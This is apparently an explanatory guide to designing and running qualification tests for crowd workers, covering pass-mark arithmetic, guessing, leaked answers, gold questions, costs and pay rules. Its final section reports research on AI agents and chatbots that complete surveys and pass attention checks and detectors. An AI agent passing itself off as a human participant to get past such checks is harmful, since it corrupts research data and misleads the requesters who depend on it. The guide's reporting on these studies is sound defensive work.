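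Suppose 1,000 people take the yes/no test with a pass mark of eight, and 400 of them are guessers. About 22 guessers pass (400 × 5.47%), along with about 558 of the 600 good workers (600 × 92.98%). Guessers make up 3.8% of the 580 people admitted, down from 40% of the candidates.

With the same test, guessers would make up 0.6% of those admitted if only 10% of the candidates were guessing, and 19% if 80% were. Published estimates of the share of bad participants range from almost none to nearly 90%, so a pass mark that worked on one platform may not work on another.

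If each guesser labels four times as many items as an honest worker, that 3.8% will still supply about 14% of the labels.

The pass rate alone is not enough to work out how many candidates were guessing. *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of the harm that AI tutors can do to learning, tested Prolific workers on ten conversations between students and tutors. Workers had to confirm or reject the type of harm assigned to each conversation and needed eight correct answers to pass. Of the 33 who took the test, 24 (73%) passed. If some candidates were flipping coins and the rest were right 90% of the time, that pass rate would suggest that about 23% were guessing. But if nobody was guessing and everyone was right 82% of the time, the expected pass rate would be 74%.

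The individual scores can help separate these explanations. A coin-flipper scores five or less 62% of the time, while a worker who is right 82% of the time does so about 2% of the time. Scores clustered around five are a sign of guessing, while many sevens are a sign that the test is hard or the instructions are unclear.

### Repeated attempts and multiple accounts

A guesser who can take the test three times has a much better chance of passing at least once:

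1 − (1 − 0.0547)³ = 15.5%.

If everyone who failed kept trying, about 62 guessers among the same 1,000 candidates would now get in, along with nearly all the good workers. Guessers would make up 9.4% of those admitted.

This calculation assumes that every attempt uses new questions. If the questions stay the same, a guesser can learn from earlier attempts and is more likely to pass.

A retake can be worth allowing because it gives good workers a second chance after an unlucky first attempt. If the requester raises the mark to nine and allows two attempts with different questions, a worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93.0% of the time, the same as with one attempt at a mark of eight, but a guesser's chance falls from 5.5% to 2.1%. However, the requester needs twice as many questions, and people who fail the first time have to take a second test.

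Extra accounts help a guesser in the same way as extra attempts. One person who guesses on 20 accounts gets at least one of them through with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0547)²⁰ = 67.5%.

With three attempts on each of the 20 accounts, the probability that at least one passes by guessing rises to about 97%. Limiting each account to one attempt is weak protection against someone with many accounts. Questions that are harder to guess protect better. With four options per question and a pass mark of eight, the same 20 accounts, with one attempt each, would have less than a 1% chance of producing a pass.

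### Answer keys that reward a fixed choice

In *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024) distinguish random guessers from "primary-choice spammers", who always select the same answer whatever the question. The binomial formula doesn't apply to primary-choice spammers, because their score depends entirely on the answer key.

If "no" is the right answer to eight of the ten questions, a worker who always clicks "no" scores eight and passes. If the answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no", that worker scores five and fails.

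An unbalanced answer key could easily have arisen in the cattle project, where "no" was the right answer for 1,628 of the 2,000 images in the yes/no task. If Morinaga and colleagues had picked ten test images at random instead of balancing them, there would have been about a 72% chance of at least eight being "no", enough for someone who clicked "no" every time to pass.

Total scores can also hide the problem in real work. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a worker who rated websites and marked almost all of them "G". This worker was right on 99.9% of the sites that were "G" and less than 1% of those that were "X". On a test with nine "G" sites and one "X" site, the worker would probably have scored nine out of ten. The average of the two accuracy rates is about 50%, the same as flipping a coin. A worker's accuracy is therefore worth calculating separately for each right answer.

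Agreement between workers is not a good substitute for an answer key here. Ba and colleagues warn that people who favour one category can inflate kappa, a standard measure of agreement, because they agree with each other without reading anything.

Someone using a less obvious form of the "always the same" strategy could answer the counting test without looking at the pictures, because they know cats normally have four legs. Six of the ten images showed an abnormal number, so this person would get at most four right.

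A perfectly balanced key is slightly easier to guess if candidates know it is balanced. Someone who marks exactly five questions "yes" and five "no" at random will score at least eight 10.3% of the time, almost twice as often as someone who flips a coin for each question. The requester can avoid this by varying the number of "yes" answers between four and six and shuffling the order.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

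The best mark depends on how much harm it does to admit a guesser compared with rejecting a good worker. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 candidates are guessers. Raising the yes/no mark from eight to nine keeps out about 18 more guessers and turns away 116 more good workers. This is worthwhile only if admitting one guesser does at least 6.6 times as much harm as rejecting one good worker.

Raising the mark from seven to eight keeps out 47 more guessers but turns away 34 more good workers. This is worthwhile if admitting a guesser does at least 0.73 times as much harm as rejecting a good worker, and eight remains the best mark until that ratio reaches 6.6.

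Suppose the test pays $1 and candidates are plentiful. With a pass mark of eight, about 56% of candidates are good workers who pass, so replacing a good worker who fails costs about $1.79. If a guesser labels 500 comments at five cents each before anybody notices, the requester loses $25, about 14 times as much. On these figures, a mark of nine is cheaper than a mark of eight.

However, this would fail 158 of the 600 good workers, and the replacement cost doesn't account for what happens to them. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) warns that dismissing many good workers can give a requester a bad reputation and make it harder to attract people later. It also points out that a worker who gets one of three tasks wrong may just have been unlucky. A worker who is right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in three tasks.

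Adding questions while keeping the pass mark at 80% can reduce both kinds of mistake, because luck matters less over a longer test. With 20 yes/no questions instead of ten, and a mark of 16, the false admission rate falls to 0.6% and the false rejection rate to 4.3%.

The requester can set limits on the share of guessers the test admits and the share of good workers it rejects, then find the shortest test that meets both. If both limits are 5%, the shortest yes/no test has 13 questions and a pass mark of 10. It admits 4.6% of guessers and rejects 3.4% of workers who are right 90% of the time.

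The limit on false admissions should be lower when each worker will label thousands of items, because a guesser who passes can then submit more bad labels. If each worker will label only 50 items, a long test may cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

### Stopping the test early

Someone who gets the first two questions wrong is unlikely to be a good worker, and asking eight more may waste time. A sequential test checks the score after every answer and stops when the evidence is strong enough to pass or fail the worker. Wald (1945) set out the standard method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

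The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the answers so far fit a good worker than a guesser. The ratio starts at 1. A good worker gets a question right with probability 0.9 and a guesser with probability 0.5, so a right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The requester chooses a limit α for the false admission rate and a limit β for the false rejection rate. The worker passes when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and fails when it falls to β/(1 − α). While the ratio is between those values, the worker gets another question.

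With the error rates of the ten-question test (α = 0.0547 and β = 0.0702), the two thresholds are about 17 and 0.074. Five right answers in a row give 1.8⁵ = 18.9, so the worker passes. Two wrong answers among the first three give 1.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.072, so the worker fails. A worker who makes only one mistake needs eight right answers in total to pass.

Good workers answer about 7.5 questions on average under these rules, and guessers about 5.6. The test wrongly admits about 4.7% of guessers and wrongly rejects about 4.5% of good workers. Both rates are below the limits because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots a threshold. A fixed-length test would need 13 questions to get both rates that low.

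Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer questions on average than the sequential probability ratio test for the two kinds of worker it is designed to separate. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving over a fixed-length test for an idealised version in which evidence arrives continuously. When the two error limits are equal, the average saving is 46% at limits of 10%, 51% at 5% and 58% at 1%, and it is always between 36% and 75%. When the limits are very different, the saving can almost disappear for whichever kind of worker needs the longer test.

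The method works less well for workers whose true accuracy lies between the two values that the test compares, here perhaps 70% or 80%. There may be many of them, and according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the average length in such cases can exceed that of a fixed test. Even among workers who are right 90% of the time, about 15% would need more than ten questions. The requester should therefore set a maximum length and decide in advance what happens to anyone who reaches it.

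A more serious problem with stopping early is that a worker who passes after five questions may have seen only half of the labelling rules. A fixed test that covers every rule is easier to explain to workers and is a better choice for most jobs. Stopping early makes more sense when each question takes several minutes, for example because workers must read a long text.

Requesters can also use sequential tests after admitting workers. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) applies one to the items rather than the workers. For each item, the test compares the chance of a wrong decision with the cost of another label, and the requester stops buying labels when more are no longer worth the money.

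### How many control questions are enough

A control question is a gold question that a requester uses to measure a worker's accuracy. More controls give a better measurement but leave less time for useful work. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best number of controls for workers who estimate quantities such as prices.

In their simplest model, each worker has a personal bias, such as always guessing too low, as well as some random error. Suppose a worker answers L questions, of which c are controls. The requester uses the controls to estimate the bias and then subtracts it from the worker's other answers. If the number of workers and items is fixed, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

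(1 + 1/c) / (L − c).

The fraction is large with too few controls, because a poor bias estimate raises the top, and with too many, because the bottom shrinks when few questions are left for the real work. The best number of controls, c, is close to the square root of the total number of questions, L. For 100 questions, this rule of thumb gives ten controls and the exact formula gives nine. The best number rises to about 15 if some workers are also more erratic than others.

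The requester can use far fewer control questions by estimating the workers' biases and the true answers together, using agreement on the ordinary questions as well as the controls. But this method depends more heavily on the statistical model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler deliberately used a wrong model, almost half of all the questions had to be controls, and the method still did worse than the simpler one.

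They also tried the square-root rule on two real datasets. When 386 people predicted the points difference in American football games, the rule closely matched the best number of controls. When 155 students estimated the prices of household goods, the best number was higher than the rule predicted, but using too few controls did little harm. They concluded that the question was "unlikely to yield a definitive answer".

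*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* repeats the square-root rule as general advice on gold questions, but the rule needs some care when applied to a qualification test. The original research studied how to correct numerical estimates, not whom to admit, and it did not test yes/no labels. The rule also gives the total number of gold questions a worker sees, including those in the main task. For someone who will answer 10,000 questions, it suggests 100 gold questions, which is far too many for a qualification test but easy to spread through the main task.

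Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because workers can more easily cheat a check that relies on only a few. They also modelled workers who receive a bonus for passing a check and can choose how hard to try. If a worker's accuracy were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially as the number of questions grew. But a more precise check also lets workers reduce their effort until they are only just good enough to pass. As a result, the uncertainty in the model about whether a worker will pass shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from ten questions to 100 would cut it by a factor of about 4.5.

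### What the arithmetic cannot catch

These calculations use only one fact about a worker, the chance p of a right answer. The test can't stop anyone who is able to answer correctly, whatever that person does afterwards. Someone who understands the task, gets each answer right 90% of the time and runs 20 accounts will get about 19 of them through.

Raising the pass mark can increase the proportion of passing candidates who copied their answers from a language model. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time and honest workers are right 90% of the time. With a mark of eight out of ten, nearly all the copiers and 93% of the honest workers pass. With a mark of ten, 82% of the copiers still pass, but only 35% of the honest workers do.

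## Running the test, paying for it and watching workers afterwards

It is best to run a qualification test as a small paid job, then release the main task slowly to the people who pass. A requester who releases the whole task at once may pay for thousands of bad labels before looking at any of them.

| Step | What to record | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Post the test as a paid job | Version of the questions, pay, who opened it and who gave up | Most people give up halfway |
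| 2. Grade it | Every answer and the time taken, not only the score | Many people give the same wrong answer, or the pass rate jumps |
| 3. Review borderline cases | The decision and the reason | Reviewers keep overruling the same question |
| 4. Grant the custom qualification | Account, date, score and test version | Several passing accounts share a device or address |
| 5. Invite those who passed | Who was invited and who came | Hardly anyone comes |
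| 6. Release a small first batch | Labels and time per item for each worker | One worker nearly always picks the same answer |
| 7. Hide gold questions in the work | Which ones each worker has seen, and a running score | Perfect gold answers beside poor ordinary ones |
| 8. Pause or remove workers whose accuracy falls | The evidence, the message sent and the labels replaced | Several workers fail on the same gold question |

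### From grading to the first batch

If the pass mark is eight out of ten, the borderline cases are mainly the people who scored seven. The requester should read their written reasons, if the test asked for any, and check whether they all missed the same question. If that question is faulty, the requester should rescore everyone, including people who failed by more than one mark.

Software can now do much of the grading. Toloka, a labelling platform, describes its current system in *Screen annotators with Exams for higher-quality data*. The system can match answers exactly against a key, use a language model to compare an answer such as a drawn box with a reference answer, or apply the main task's quality criteria. The requester should still check a sample of the language model's grades by hand.

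Prolific's equivalent of a custom qualification is a list of participant IDs. A researcher can run the test as one study, then restrict a second study to the people who passed, using an "allowlist" for a one-off job or a saved group for repeated jobs.

Many workers who pass the test may never return for the main task. Vliegendhart, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating Factors Influencing Crowdsourcing Tasks with High Imaginative Load*, qualified 81 Mechanical Turk workers and offered them 405 assignments. They expected the work to take about a day, but workers completed only ten assignments the next day. A second round qualified 79 more people, and only one of them started the main task within 24 hours.

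The researchers suspected that the test had misled workers about the main task. Its title mentioned movies and music, but the task was to guess which files people were sharing on an imaginary program. They eventually opened the task to everyone, and the written answers were still good. A requester can reduce this kind of loss by describing the main task accurately in the test, inviting people quickly and qualifying more workers than the job needs. Toloka's 2023 exam guide also advises closing the test once enough people have passed, so that nobody wastes time on it.

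The first batch should be small enough for the researchers to read. *VQA Therapy* (2023), a project in which workers outlined the part of an image that an answer referred to, inspected ten random tasks from each of its 20 workers at least three times during their first three days. The researchers gave feedback each time and answered questions by email or video call. Twelve workers had no problems at the first inspection, 18 at the second and all 20 at the third. If the researchers had dismissed everyone whose work had problems at the first inspection, they would have lost eight people who soon learned the task.

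Mixing the items within a batch also helps. In *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, Eickhoff and de Vries had workers judge whether web pages were relevant to search queries. When each batch contained one page and ten queries, the researchers classed 29% of the workers as malicious. That share fell by 31% when each batch had one query and ten pages, and by another 15% with random pairs, which would leave it at about 17%. They concluded that varied batches were less attractive to people hoping to rush or automate the work.

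### Leaked answers and retakes

Workers can share test answers on forums, as Krause, Hall and Caton warn in *Is Quality Control Pointless?* A sudden rise in the pass rate is often the easiest sign to notice. If 50 people take the test each day and 30% normally pass, chance alone will produce 19 or more passes about one day in seven, but 25 or more only about once in 400 days.

A jump like that can also have an innocent cause, such as a link on a forum for experienced workers. The requester can replace the questions with new ones of similar difficulty and see whether the pass rate falls back.

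Identical wrong answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs, so some will match by chance, especially if one wrong option is tempting. A match is more suspicious if almost nobody else chose those options, or if the written answers match word for word. When Vliegendhart and colleagues tried their task on another platform, Samasource, they found identical pasted answers from several worker IDs at one internet address.

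A rotating pool of questions makes leaked answers less useful. If each applicant gets ten questions at random from a pool of 20, someone who has seen another applicant's test will recognise five on average. With a pool of 40, the average falls to 2.5. People can still collect the whole pool over time, so the requester should retire old questions.

The requester can also write two similar versions of a question with opposite answers. For example, "My landlord called me a worthless idiot" reports an insult, while "You're a worthless idiot, just like my landlord" insults the person addressed. Someone working from a leaked key may give the answer that belongs to the other version. A careless reader could also make this mistake once, but several such mistakes would be hard to explain by carelessness.

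Toloka's guide describes how to give workers up to five attempts by loading five pages of ten questions each. Five attempts is generous for a yes/no test with a pass mark of eight, since someone guessing at random would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once, compared with 5.5% on a single attempt. One retake, on another day and with new questions, is usually enough. Before the retake, the requester can tell workers which rule they misunderstood without revealing which answers were wrong.

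### Why one pass is not enough

The person who passes the test may not be the one who does the work. Eickhoff and de Vries received several survey responses from the same worker IDs, and these responses gave contradictory ages, marital statuses and origins. They suspected that offices full of people were sharing an account. If so, one capable person could pass the test for everyone.

Even when the person who took the test also does the work, a good score doesn't guarantee good labels. Of the 45 workers who passed the *QuALITY* reading test, Pang and colleagues later removed 11 for low accuracy, most of them after the first or second round. Some may have stopped trying, while others may have done better than usual on the test or struggled with longer texts.

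The evidence on long-term workers is more reassuring. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* followed Mechanical Turk workers on three image-related jobs that lasted three to nine months. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy barely changed. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking them.

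However, about 7% of the long-term workers on the description job, and 2% on the question-writing job, began giving repetitive answers that would fit almost any image. These answers could be factually correct, so gold questions that only check facts would miss them. The figures also predate Mechanical Turk's worst years, and the analysis excluded people who quit early.

The paper also reports a test of whether workers do only as much as they need to get paid. Workers faced rejection if their accuracy on hidden checks fell below a limit, randomly set at either 96% or 70%. Average accuracy was 94% to 95% with the strict limit and about 93% with the loose one, a difference that could be due to chance. The strict limit mostly made people leave. Of the 267 workers under that limit who could see their own rating, 200 stopped after falling below it.

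Workers' early accuracy was a good guide to their later accuracy. Among people who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the average for all workers. This supports checking work closely at the start. The paper suggests checking less often once a worker has proved reliable, but stopping the checks completely would be risky because an account can pass to someone else.

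Krause and colleagues found that merely announcing a test might be enough to improve the work. They gave CrowdFlower workers language tasks under five conditions, including no quality control, a real introductory test, and a prominent announcement of a test that never took place. Judges rated the answers 0.63 out of 1 on average with no control, 0.79 with the real test and 0.80 with the announcement alone. With no control, 22 of 52 workers averaged below 0.6, compared with 11 of 217 in the other four conditions combined.

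The researchers concluded that the announcement drove bad workers away, although it could also have made the same kinds of people try harder. They expected workers to notice eventually that the test didn't exist, so a requester can't rely on the bluff for a long project. Workers would also have good reason to distrust a requester who tried it.

### How often to hide gold questions

Suppose an admitted worker who used to get 90% of yes/no questions right starts answering at random. The requester scores the hidden gold questions in groups of ten and investigates anyone who gets fewer than seven right in a group. A worker answering at random will score below seven in about 83% of groups, and a worker who is still 90% accurate will do so in about 1.3%.

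How much damage the coin-flipper does first depends on how often the gold questions appear. The table assumes that each label costs five cents.

| Gold share of all questions | Ordinary labels by the tenth gold question | Wrong labels among them | Cost of the gold questions for 10,000 ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | About 495 | $5 |
| 5% | 190 | About 95 | $26 |
| 10% | 90 | About 45 | $56 |

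Toloka's guide recommends that at least 1% of questions be checks, which is very little when one worker can submit hundreds of labels in a day. The long-term study used three checks in every 58 questions, or about 5%. That rate is a sensible starting point for a large, cheap labelling job, with perhaps 10% in each worker's first batch.

Smaller drops in accuracy take longer to detect. A worker whose accuracy slips from 90% to 75% will get fewer than seven right in only 22% of groups of ten gold questions. If 5% of all questions are gold, the worker will answer about 900 questions on average before the alarm.

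False alarms also become more likely over a long task. Someone who stays 90% accurate over 10,000 questions will go through 50 groups of ten gold questions, and has a 47% chance of getting fewer than seven right in at least one group. After one bad group, the requester should therefore pause the worker and read some of their ordinary labels. If the requester instead removed workers automatically after two bad groups in a row, the careful worker's risk of removal would be less than 1%, but the coin-flipper would get at least 400 questions before removal instead of 200.

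The requester also needs enough gold questions to stop workers recognising them. If 5% of questions are gold, someone who answers 10,000 questions will see 500 gold ones. If the pool contains only 100, each will appear five times on average. The long-term study had 11,290 different checks to keep workers from memorising them.

Workers who lose access should have a way to regain it if the problem might be an honest misunderstanding. In one example from Toloka's guide, workers who score at least 70% on hidden checks can keep working, while those who score 40% to 69% must do well enough on a short "retry" set with known answers to regain access. The guide allows requesters to pay nothing for the retry set, but paying is fairer, since some workers will need it because of bad luck or unclear instructions.

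### What an admitted worker costs

Pang and colleagues paid $5 to each of the 148 people who took their reading test and another $5 to each of the 45 who passed. The total was $965, or about $21.44 per admitted worker before platform fees. CloudResearch's platform Connect adds 25% for academic and non-profit researchers and 40% for everyone else, according to *How many participants are you recruiting?* With those fees, the same payments would cost $26.81 or $30.02 per admitted worker.

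The general formula is

cost per admitted worker = t / s + b,

where t is the payment for taking the test, s is the share of people who pass and b is any bonus for passing. A low pass rate quickly becomes expensive. If only 2.9% had passed, as in the project that accepted 29 of 1,000 applicants, the same terms would have cost about $177 per admitted worker.

Screening workers can still be cheaper than paying for work that is later discarded. The main reading task in *QuALITY* paid $6.50 plus an average bonus of $8.13, so admitting a worker cost about as much as one and a half tasks. If the researchers had skipped the test and later discarded all work from the 103 people who would have failed it, one task from each of them would have cost $669.50 before bonuses. At that rate, the $965 test is cheaper if those people would have done more than 1.44 tasks each on average.

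This comparison overstates the test's savings somewhat, because some workers who failed would have produced usable work. If half of their answers were worth keeping, the break-even point would double to about 2.9 tasks. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time needed to find bad answers and replace them.

The test didn't remove all of those later costs. The $965 comes to $28.38 for each of the 34 workers whom the researchers did not remove for low accuracy. When a worker's accuracy fell below 75% in a round, the researchers discarded all their answers from that round and had others redo the work. Replacing ten tasks at the average rate would cost about $146, nearly as much as admitting seven workers. The researchers excluded unusually hard or ambiguous passages from the accuracy calculation so that workers wouldn't lose access because of a bad text.

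A $5 test would be too expensive for most five-cent labels, since $21.44 buys more than 400 of them. Ten test questions at the normal rate cost 50 cents per person, or $1 per admitted worker if half the people pass.

### What workers said about pay and rejection

An unpaid test shifts the cost from the requester to the applicants. If the test in *QuALITY* had been unpaid, 103 people would have read a 3,000-word passage and answered questions for nothing. A newcomer may already have done weeks of badly paid work to reach the minimum task count.

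Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Of 207 responses, they dropped 59 as spam or incomplete. The lowest pay that workers would accept averaged $13.72 an hour, with a median of $12. Bonuses would increase their effort, said 73.0% of respondents, and 49.3% said higher normal pay would, but some trusted bonuses only from requesters with a good reputation.

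Workers in the survey also preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high but uncertain pay. One said that "extremely high pay rates cause rushing", because people try to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. The paper recommends about $15 an hour and warns that paying much more lowers quality. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly workers' comments and earlier reports, since the survey didn't compare the quality of work at different pay rates. A requester who wants to pay more can limit how many tasks each person may do, which removes much of the reason to rush.

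Minimum response times were a poor way to make people careful. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5% of respondents said they spent the extra time on other things. Some respondents (22.4%) had had work unfairly rejected for being too fast. Recording how long people take is still worthwhile, but a fast worker with correct answers may just be experienced. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work based on time unless the speed is humanly impossible.

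Unexplained rejections also frustrated respondents. About 40% said a requester's approval rate affected how hard they worked, and 36.2% said it affected whether they started. The paper recommends paid qualification tasks partly because they reduce the need to reject work later.

These answers may not be reliable, because the survey took the first people who responded and relied on their own accounts. For example, 70.4% said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, which is surprising given the low wages other studies found there. But the complaints about rejection are consistent with how approval rates worked on the platform.

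The requester should approve and pay for every honest attempt at the test, even if the worker fails, and withhold only the qualification. Workers who fail should be told their score, the pass mark and whether they can try again. Anyone who loses access later should get a similar explanation and be paid for work already done in good faith.

### Current rules on Prolific and Connect

Prolific requires researchers to pay everyone they screen out. The minimum is £0.10 or $0.14 for screening that takes a minute or less. The researcher sets a fixed reward and a maximum number of people to screen out in advance, and the study pauses if it reaches that number. Prolific's *Can I be screened out of a study?* tells participants that being screened out does not affect their account and that they will receive a notification.

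Most qualification tests take longer than a minute and are easier to run as a separate study. Prolific's *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement* gives a minimum of £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12. A ten-minute test would pay at least £1 or $1.33, and £1.50 or $2 at the recommended rate. Prolific advises researchers to keep screening questions vague so that people can't guess which answer will get them in. That makes sense for finding people with a particular trait, such as owning a poodle, but researchers should tell workers openly what a test of labelling skill is testing.

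Connect requires at least $7.50 an hour for any part of a project, including screening. According to CloudResearch's *How to Use Completion Branches to Pay Participants Fairly on Connect*, Connect's product lead said in May 2025 that the shortest screening period a researcher could set was two minutes, which makes the minimum payment 25 cents. Ending someone's participation with partial payment harms their quality score less than a rejection does, if at all.

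CloudResearch, however, allows researchers to reject people who fail an attention check and not pay them. It's unclear which rule should apply to a qualification test, because a wrong answer could mean that the worker wasn't reading or didn't understand the task. Unless there is clear evidence of cheating, the requester should treat a failed test as a screening result and pay for the worker's time.

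## Workers who use language models, and AI agents

When a program can answer the questions in a qualification test, a pass no longer shows that a person answered them. Programs can probably pass most short tests. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the comprehension question from one of their surveys to ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released in 2025, and each answered it correctly.

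Attention checks don't help much either. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes an experiment at Prolific in which 86% of people and 68% of AI agents passed a set of four attention checks. If 10% of applicants were agents, removing everyone who failed would lower the agents' share only to about 8%.

A worker who copies from a chatbot may outscore an honest one. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) found that participants who appeared to have outsourced their answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations puts the average outsourcer above about 93% of the others.

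### Three kinds of AI use

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three things that people often lump together:

- **AI-assisted answers.** A person takes part and gets some of the answers from a language model.
- **An agent sent to one survey.** A person gives an agent the link, and the agent completes the survey.
- **An agent living on a platform.** The agent completes surveys through the platform without human involvement.

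AI agents and workers who use language models need different defences. An identity check makes it harder for an agent to get its own account, but doesn't stop a verified person from handing the work to an agent. Software that detects automated browsing may catch that agent, but it won't catch a person who asks a chatbot for the answer and then selects it by hand.

### How often workers get help from a chatbot

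The best-known estimate, that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models, comes from a very small study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). In June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers.

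The classifier gave 21 of the summaries (46%) at least a 50% chance of being machine-written, and 15 of them (33%) at least a 98% chance. With so few summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%. The researchers chose the task because it was laborious for people and easy for a model, so the result is not a good guide to jobs like labelling photographs. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a share of about a third in a similar experiment a month later with 168 workers on Prolific.

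Xu and Malkin used a more ordinary task, a survey about drones and privacy that 250 people in the United States took in July and August 2025. The researchers suspected AI use if someone copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted text at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected AI use by four of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%).

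Some of the Mechanical Turk workers who admitted using AI may have been clicking at random, but the pasting rules had already flagged all but two of them, and without those two the share is still about 80%. However, about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few organised groups may account for much of the total. The Prolific figure is also imprecise, since four people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%, but Asher and colleagues got a similar result, about 9%, from the typing records of 928 Prolific participants that summer.

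These studies all infer AI use from the text or from how the worker entered it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, along with records of when each worker started and finished each task. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

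In 12,564 of these submissions, the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message while the task was open. A language model then read the messages and judged that ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total.

In the same records, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. ChatGPT use in this group can accurately be reported as two-thirds of workers or as one submission in a hundred, which helps to explain why published estimates look so far apart.

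The 21 heaviest users, 5% of workers, accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.40%. This concentration is a problem for labelling jobs, where one worker may label thousands of items. A requester who admits 30 people from a similar pool has about a 79% chance of admitting at least one of these heavy users.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the unassisted ones. In 60 of the assisted cases with a payment decision, the conversation showed that the study's instructions had explicitly prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

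The 1% figure covers only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the workers used another chatbot more than once a month, so it may miss some chatbot use. On the other hand, everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably makes the figure higher than it would be for Prolific as a whole. Errors by the language model that read the messages matter less, because the share would have been only 1.76% even if every overlapping conversation had supplied an answer.

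A bigger problem is that workers chose whether to share their chat histories and, later, their Prolific records. It is reassuring that people who shared only their chat histories used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared both. But someone who rents accounts or runs agents would be unlikely to share either. The study is good evidence that established workers seldom use ChatGPT on a typical Prolific task, but much weaker evidence about determined cheats.

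Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers who had not been selected for using AI. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study at some point. Other participants saw lists of statements, with the statement about AI use in one of the lists, and reported only how many were true. This method, which hides each person's answer, gave an estimate of 14.2%, not clearly different from the 11.3% who said so directly.

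### How many agents turn up

Full agents seem to be rarer than chatbot help, at least on the better platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) used software to look for signs of automated browsing among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The software flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

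Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. The lead author told Retraction Watch that their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). When the team gave three AI chatbots the same survey, they outperformed people on nearly every measure.

Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Two authors work there and a third used to advise the company. The participants had high approval ratings, so the study provides little evidence about new accounts.

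The detector had made no mistakes in an earlier trial with about 125 people and five agents, in which each agent took the survey 25 times. But a detector that misses about 11% of an agent's attempts could still catch all 25. The trial also can't show how the detector would perform against other agents.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. If agents caused all the extra failures, they would make up nearly 4% of participants even on the platform with the lowest failure rate. But the gap is an unreliable count of agents, because people at home may be more distracted than people taking a test in front of a researcher, and distracted people might fail too.

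Both studies found large differences between platforms, so an industry-wide average would be of little use to a requester. The figures could also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### The dispute over Westwood's agent

Much of the alarm began in November 2025, when Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported that an AI agent could complete surveys while passing nearly all the standard quality checks. In his abstract, reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he calls this a "potential existential threat" to unsupervised online research.

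Rothschild and colleagues accept that AI poses challenges but think Westwood overstates them. They mainly object that finishing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each account across many studies and check its devices and behaviour, so an agent would have to build a believable history without arousing suspicion.

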